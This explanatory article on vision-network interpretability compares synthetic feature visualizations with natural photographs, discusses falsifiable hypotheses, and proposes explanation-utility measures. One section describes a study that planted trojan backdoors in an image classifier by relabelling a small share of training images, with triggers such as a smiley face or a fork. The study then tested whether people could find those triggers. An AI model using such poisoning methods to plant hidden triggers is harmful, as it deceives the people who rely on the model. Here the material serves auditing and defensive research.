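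## What should the missing advantage change in interpretability research?

Researchers should test any new way of visualizing units against ordinary photographs, and treat interpretations based on synthetic images as guesses until other evidence supports them. The experiments give no reason to abandon synthetic images altogether, since they may still suggest ideas that photographs miss and may be the best option when no available photograph contains what the network responds to.

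### Tests that a method could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition. They want researchers to propose falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that evidence could show to be wrong.

They demonstrate this by improving one claim step by step. The claim that neurons selective for some feature are the foundation of a network's function is too vague to be proved false. The claim that such neurons exist could be proved false, but finding them wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better version is that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version is that switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and that the loss should grow with the neurons' selectivity. The experiment can then also test whether the network relies more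 on directions that combine several neurons, in which case switching off those directions should do more damage than switching off single neurons.

The prediction that synthetic images would help viewers more than photographs came from the occlusion experiment, not from the 2017 argument for feature visualization. The experiment did not find this advantage.

Leavitt and Morcos criticise both synthetic images and the photographs that activate a unit most. Either can encourage people to assume that a picture represents the unit's whole behaviour, or that the unit has one clearly defined function. Borowski and colleagues argue that visualization methods should improve on the baseline set by natural photographs.

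That demand resembles a control that Leavitt and Morcos recommend for heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps for a trained network before and after replacing its weights with random ones. Many heatmap methods produced nearly the same result both times. The heatmaps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network. They had looked convincing because people notice edges anyway. For feature visualization, a simple comparison with photographs shows how much the more elaborate method adds.

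A method can do worse than a simpler one on one task and still be useful for another. Researchers who claim that their method shows precisely which part of an object matters should test it on a task that requires this precision, which the selection task does not, and include photographs for comparison.

#### Are single units the right thing to explain?

Leavitt and Morcos also doubt that understanding single units would explain much about a network. They review studies of class selectivity, which measures how much a unit's response varies between classes of image. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. But when others switched off many units at once, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

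Switching off a unit after training has a weakness, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore discouraged selectivity during training. The networks' performance largely held up, and some performed better. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to patterns spread across many units.

These results make it risky to assume that a network depends on a unit just because the unit's visualization is clear. They don't show that understandable units are unimportant, though. A curve detector responds to wheels, cups and snakes, so its class selectivity may be low even though a person can easily say what it detects.

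*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to more recent work and finds that research on causes and mechanisms inside networks more often states hypotheses that could fail, though most are only weakly or moderately falsifiable. To help find faults, such a claim would need a stable unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success. A feature visualization doesn't provide any of these by itself.

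### Synthetic images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that a synthetic image only has to suggest what a unit detects, and that other evidence can then test the suggestion. Leavitt and Morcos accept that an interpretability method can supply the intuition behind a hypothesis that researchers test by other means.

*Zoom In*, published in the online journal *Distill*, is a good example. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units of InceptionV1 detect curves, and feature visualization was only one of them. They also looked at photographs that activated the units and tested the units on artificial curves with different orientations. When they rotated a photograph, the response passed from one curve unit to the next. They examined the weights that build the detectors and the later units that use them, and they made their own curve detector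 by setting weights by hand.

The units could have failed to respond to the artificial curves, and their weights could have made no sense as a way of detecting curves. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a synthetic image correctly. Olah and colleagues published these arguments before the first experiment comparing synthetic images with photographs, but the arguments still show how researchers can use feature visualization without relying on it alone.

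This defence supports the conclusion about curves more than it supports feature visualization. Photographs can suggest hypotheses too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found and tested curve detectors in a vision transformer without a synthetic image. Its researchers identified candidates by inspecting photographs and small pieces of them, then plotted how strongly each candidate responded to curves at different angles, a test that the *Distill* researchers had used. Each detector in the transformer's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles.

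Curves are also unusually easy to test because anyone can draw them at any angle. The same transformer has a feature that responds to the foreheads of various animals, and foreheads are harder to vary precisely than angles. Guesses are likely to be hardest to check for complicated units like this one, where people most need good guesses.

Synthetic images would be worth using, even if they were no better than photographs on average, as long as they often led people to a correct hypothesis that they had missed with photographs. In the 2023 study of nine networks, the units that people understood from photographs were often not the ones they understood from synthetic images, so the two kinds of image might complement each other. But people in the occlusion experiment who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only photographs.

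In a more direct experiment, people would write down what they think a unit detects after seeing its photographs, then could revise their answer after seeing synthetic images. For the dog's-eye unit, someone might change "dogs' faces" to "dogs' eyes". The researchers could test both answers by covering the eyes or showing them alone, and count how often a revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A second group could revise their answers after seeing more photographs instead, to separate the effect of the synthetic images from that of a second look.

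Zimmermann and colleagues write on the occlusion study's web page that feature visualizations still have "an important place" in interpretability, but that people need realistic expectations of them. They offer their task as a challenging test for new methods.

### When no photograph shows the feature

Photographs that activate a unit come from a collection that may not include what causes a network to fail. Optimisation doesn't have this limit because it builds an image from scratch. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether people could use images made this way to find faults the researchers had planted.

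The faults, called trojans, each make the network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the picture. Casper and colleagues planted 12 in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images and training it further. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
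| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A change to the look of the whole image | Jaguar-style markings make it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any picture. The other half worked only on pictures of one class. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a red wolf as a goose but didn't have this effect on other animals.

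#### Finding the triggers

The researchers compared nine methods of producing images that reveal a trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, covering two kinds of unit and two ways of representing the image. The other five were:

- TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct triggers.
- Adversarial patches, which are small images optimised to make a network give a chosen label when someone pastes them into a picture.
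- Two methods that use an image generator to make such patches look more like real objects.
- SNAFUE, which searches for real image patches that have the same effect.

The study had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. For each trojan, nine of the groups saw ten images from a single method, a different one for each group, and the tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. Participants then chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5% correct.

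No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average. The two generator methods, SNAFUE, and one version of feature visualization did best. That version visualized the output unit for the wrong label, such as "bullfrog", and used a small network to draw the image. The versions that built the image from waves, as the 2017 recipe does, were among the worst and showed no convincing success. How researchers represent the image during optimisation can therefore greatly affect the results, so a poor result for one recipe doesn't show that the others would also do poorly.

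Visualizing hidden units helped less than visualizing the output unit. To choose the hidden units, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and kept the ten that most increased the score for the wrong label. They suggest that several units together usually detect a trigger, and that images of single units also show many irrelevant things. This would be a practical example of Leavitt and Morcos's worry about single units.

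None of the methods worked for the style trojans. People who saw images from all nine methods did best overall, but their lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together because it was hard to predict which would work for a given trojan.

#### Would photographs have found them?

The experiment had no group that saw ordinary photographs chosen for activating the network, so it can't show how much better synthetic images work. When the trigger is a smiley face and the photo collection contains none, the photographs that most activate the bullfrog unit will probably show frogs, which don't help people identify the trigger. In that case, any method that lets people do better than chance seems to have a clear advantage over photographs.

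The fork is different because many ordinary photographs contain forks. To plant this trojan, the researchers relabelled about one in 1,500 training images. ImageNet's training set has nearly 1.3 million images, so roughly 850 pictures with forks would have carried the label "cicada", alongside about 1,300 pictures of actual cicadas. Anyone who looked through these images would soon notice the forks.

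Someone without the altered training set would have a harder time finding the forks. If forks are equally common in the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 photographs contain one, and the network would call about ten of them cicadas. The nine photographs that activate the cicada unit most might still all show insects. The forks would be much easier to find among the photographs that the network wrongly calls cicadas. For the four trojans with natural triggers, then, well-chosen photographs might have worked about as well as the synthetic images, but the study doesn't show which would have worked better.

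SNAFUE comes closest to testing photographs. It makes synthetic patches that cause the network to give the wrong label, then searches a collection of natural patches for those that produce similar activations. It keeps the natural patches that most reliably cause the wrong label when pasted into another picture. People therefore see pieces of real images, but the program uses synthetic images to find them.

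This suggests that optimisation may be good for finding what a network responds to, while photographs are better for showing the result to people. The forced-choice experiments did not test this combination. Casper and colleagues similarly prefer natural patches because people often struggle to describe synthetic images, which may also affect the network through patterns that people don't notice.

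The case for synthesis is strongest when researchers are looking for rare failures or don't have the network's training data. It is weaker for the units in the 2020 and 2021 experiments, because the natural exemplars came from ImageNet, the same collection InceptionV1 was trained on. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted trojans are probably easier to find than real faults, because networks learn them unusually strongly. Their test used 12 trojans and multiple-choice answers, so success in it is weak evidence that synthesis would help find an unknown fault without a list of options.

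### How researchers show features now

Photographs remain a standard way to show what a part of a vision network responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes it as common to show only the images that activate a feature most. A feature here is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a type of small network that Colin and colleagues also used in their 2026 study.

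The researchers show the photographs along with the small patch that activates the feature most and the class for which the feature's activation is highest. They report that these additions make features much easier to interpret. Whole photographs don't show which part of the picture matters, a basic weakness that the patch addresses. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, though, photographs blurred outside the most important patch helped people no more than ordinary ones. Showing the whole photograph beside the patch may work better, because people can see where the patch came from.

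Some researchers replace pictures with text labels, using a network such as CLIP to find which words in a prepared list best match the images that activate a feature. The 2025 paper argues that this method can't produce a description that isn't on the list or capture distinctions that CLIP doesn't make. One feature in the paper responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one of the squares the transformer divides the picture into. A label such as "corner" would leave out the condition that best predicts when the feature responds.

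Researchers still use synthetic images, sometimes as part of a larger display. Colin and colleagues, for example, combined them with photographs and heatmaps.

#### A user study with 16 people

The 2025 paper also tested whether features from sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret than single neurons. For each layer, the researchers sampled 640 displays of features and neurons and rated them without knowing which was which. They scored each display 1 for interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" or 0 for not interpretable, and added a short explanation. Because their own experience might have biased them, they also ran a user study with 16 people who were not experts in the field.

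Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

This result supports explaining learned directions instead of single units. It doesn't show whether synthetic images or photographs explain them better, because the comparison didn't include synthetic images. The ratings also measure whether people think they understand a feature, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand even when it is misleading. A stricter test could have other people read one of the short explanations and predict which of several new photographs activates the feature. A wrong explanation would then lower the score, however clear it seemed to its writer.

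### Measuring what an explanation adds

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, uses the term explanation utility for the gain over having no explanation:

$$U = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

The table applies it to the occlusion experiment, using figures from the published abstract by Zimmermann and colleagues (68% for synthetic images and 60% for no references). The margins are two standard errors and assume independent groups.

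| References | Correct | Explanation utility |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% | 8±5 points |
| Natural | 67% | 7±4 points |
| Mixed | 67% | 7±4 points |
| Blurred | 66% | 6±4 points |

By this measure, synthetic images are better than no explanation. A paper that reported only the first row could present 8 points as a success, and readers wouldn't learn that photographs do about as well without any optimisation. Someone choosing between the two would learn more from the difference in their utilities, which here is 1 point, with a margin of about 5.

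*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing methods with simpler baselines. Its examples include random directions, individual neurons and probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. These baselines change what is explained, not how it is shown to people, so a study could follow this advice without testing whether a synthetic image is more helpful than a photograph of the same feature. Adding a group that sees only photographs would test this.

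Utility also depends on the task. Synthetic images made with the same method had a utility of about 32 points in the first laboratory experiment, so utility measures how well an explanation serves a particular purpose rather than its general quality.

The survey also proposes measuring how much people's interpretations agree, for example with Cohen's kappa. Agreement needs a baseline too, because people can agree by using the same shortcut. In the occlusion experiment, people agreed with each other more when they saw no reference images than when they saw synthetic ones.

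For finding faults, the survey proposes debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix an error when they have an explanation. The trojan experiment had people identify triggers instead, but a similar calculation works for that task. If people without images would have guessed correctly 12.5% of the time, even the best single method raised that rate by less than 37.5 percentage points on average. Repeating the experiment with one group that sees no images and another that sees photographs would measure the guessing rate directly. It would also show whether synthetic images help more than photographs only for triggers the photographs lack, such as the smiley face, or also for forks.
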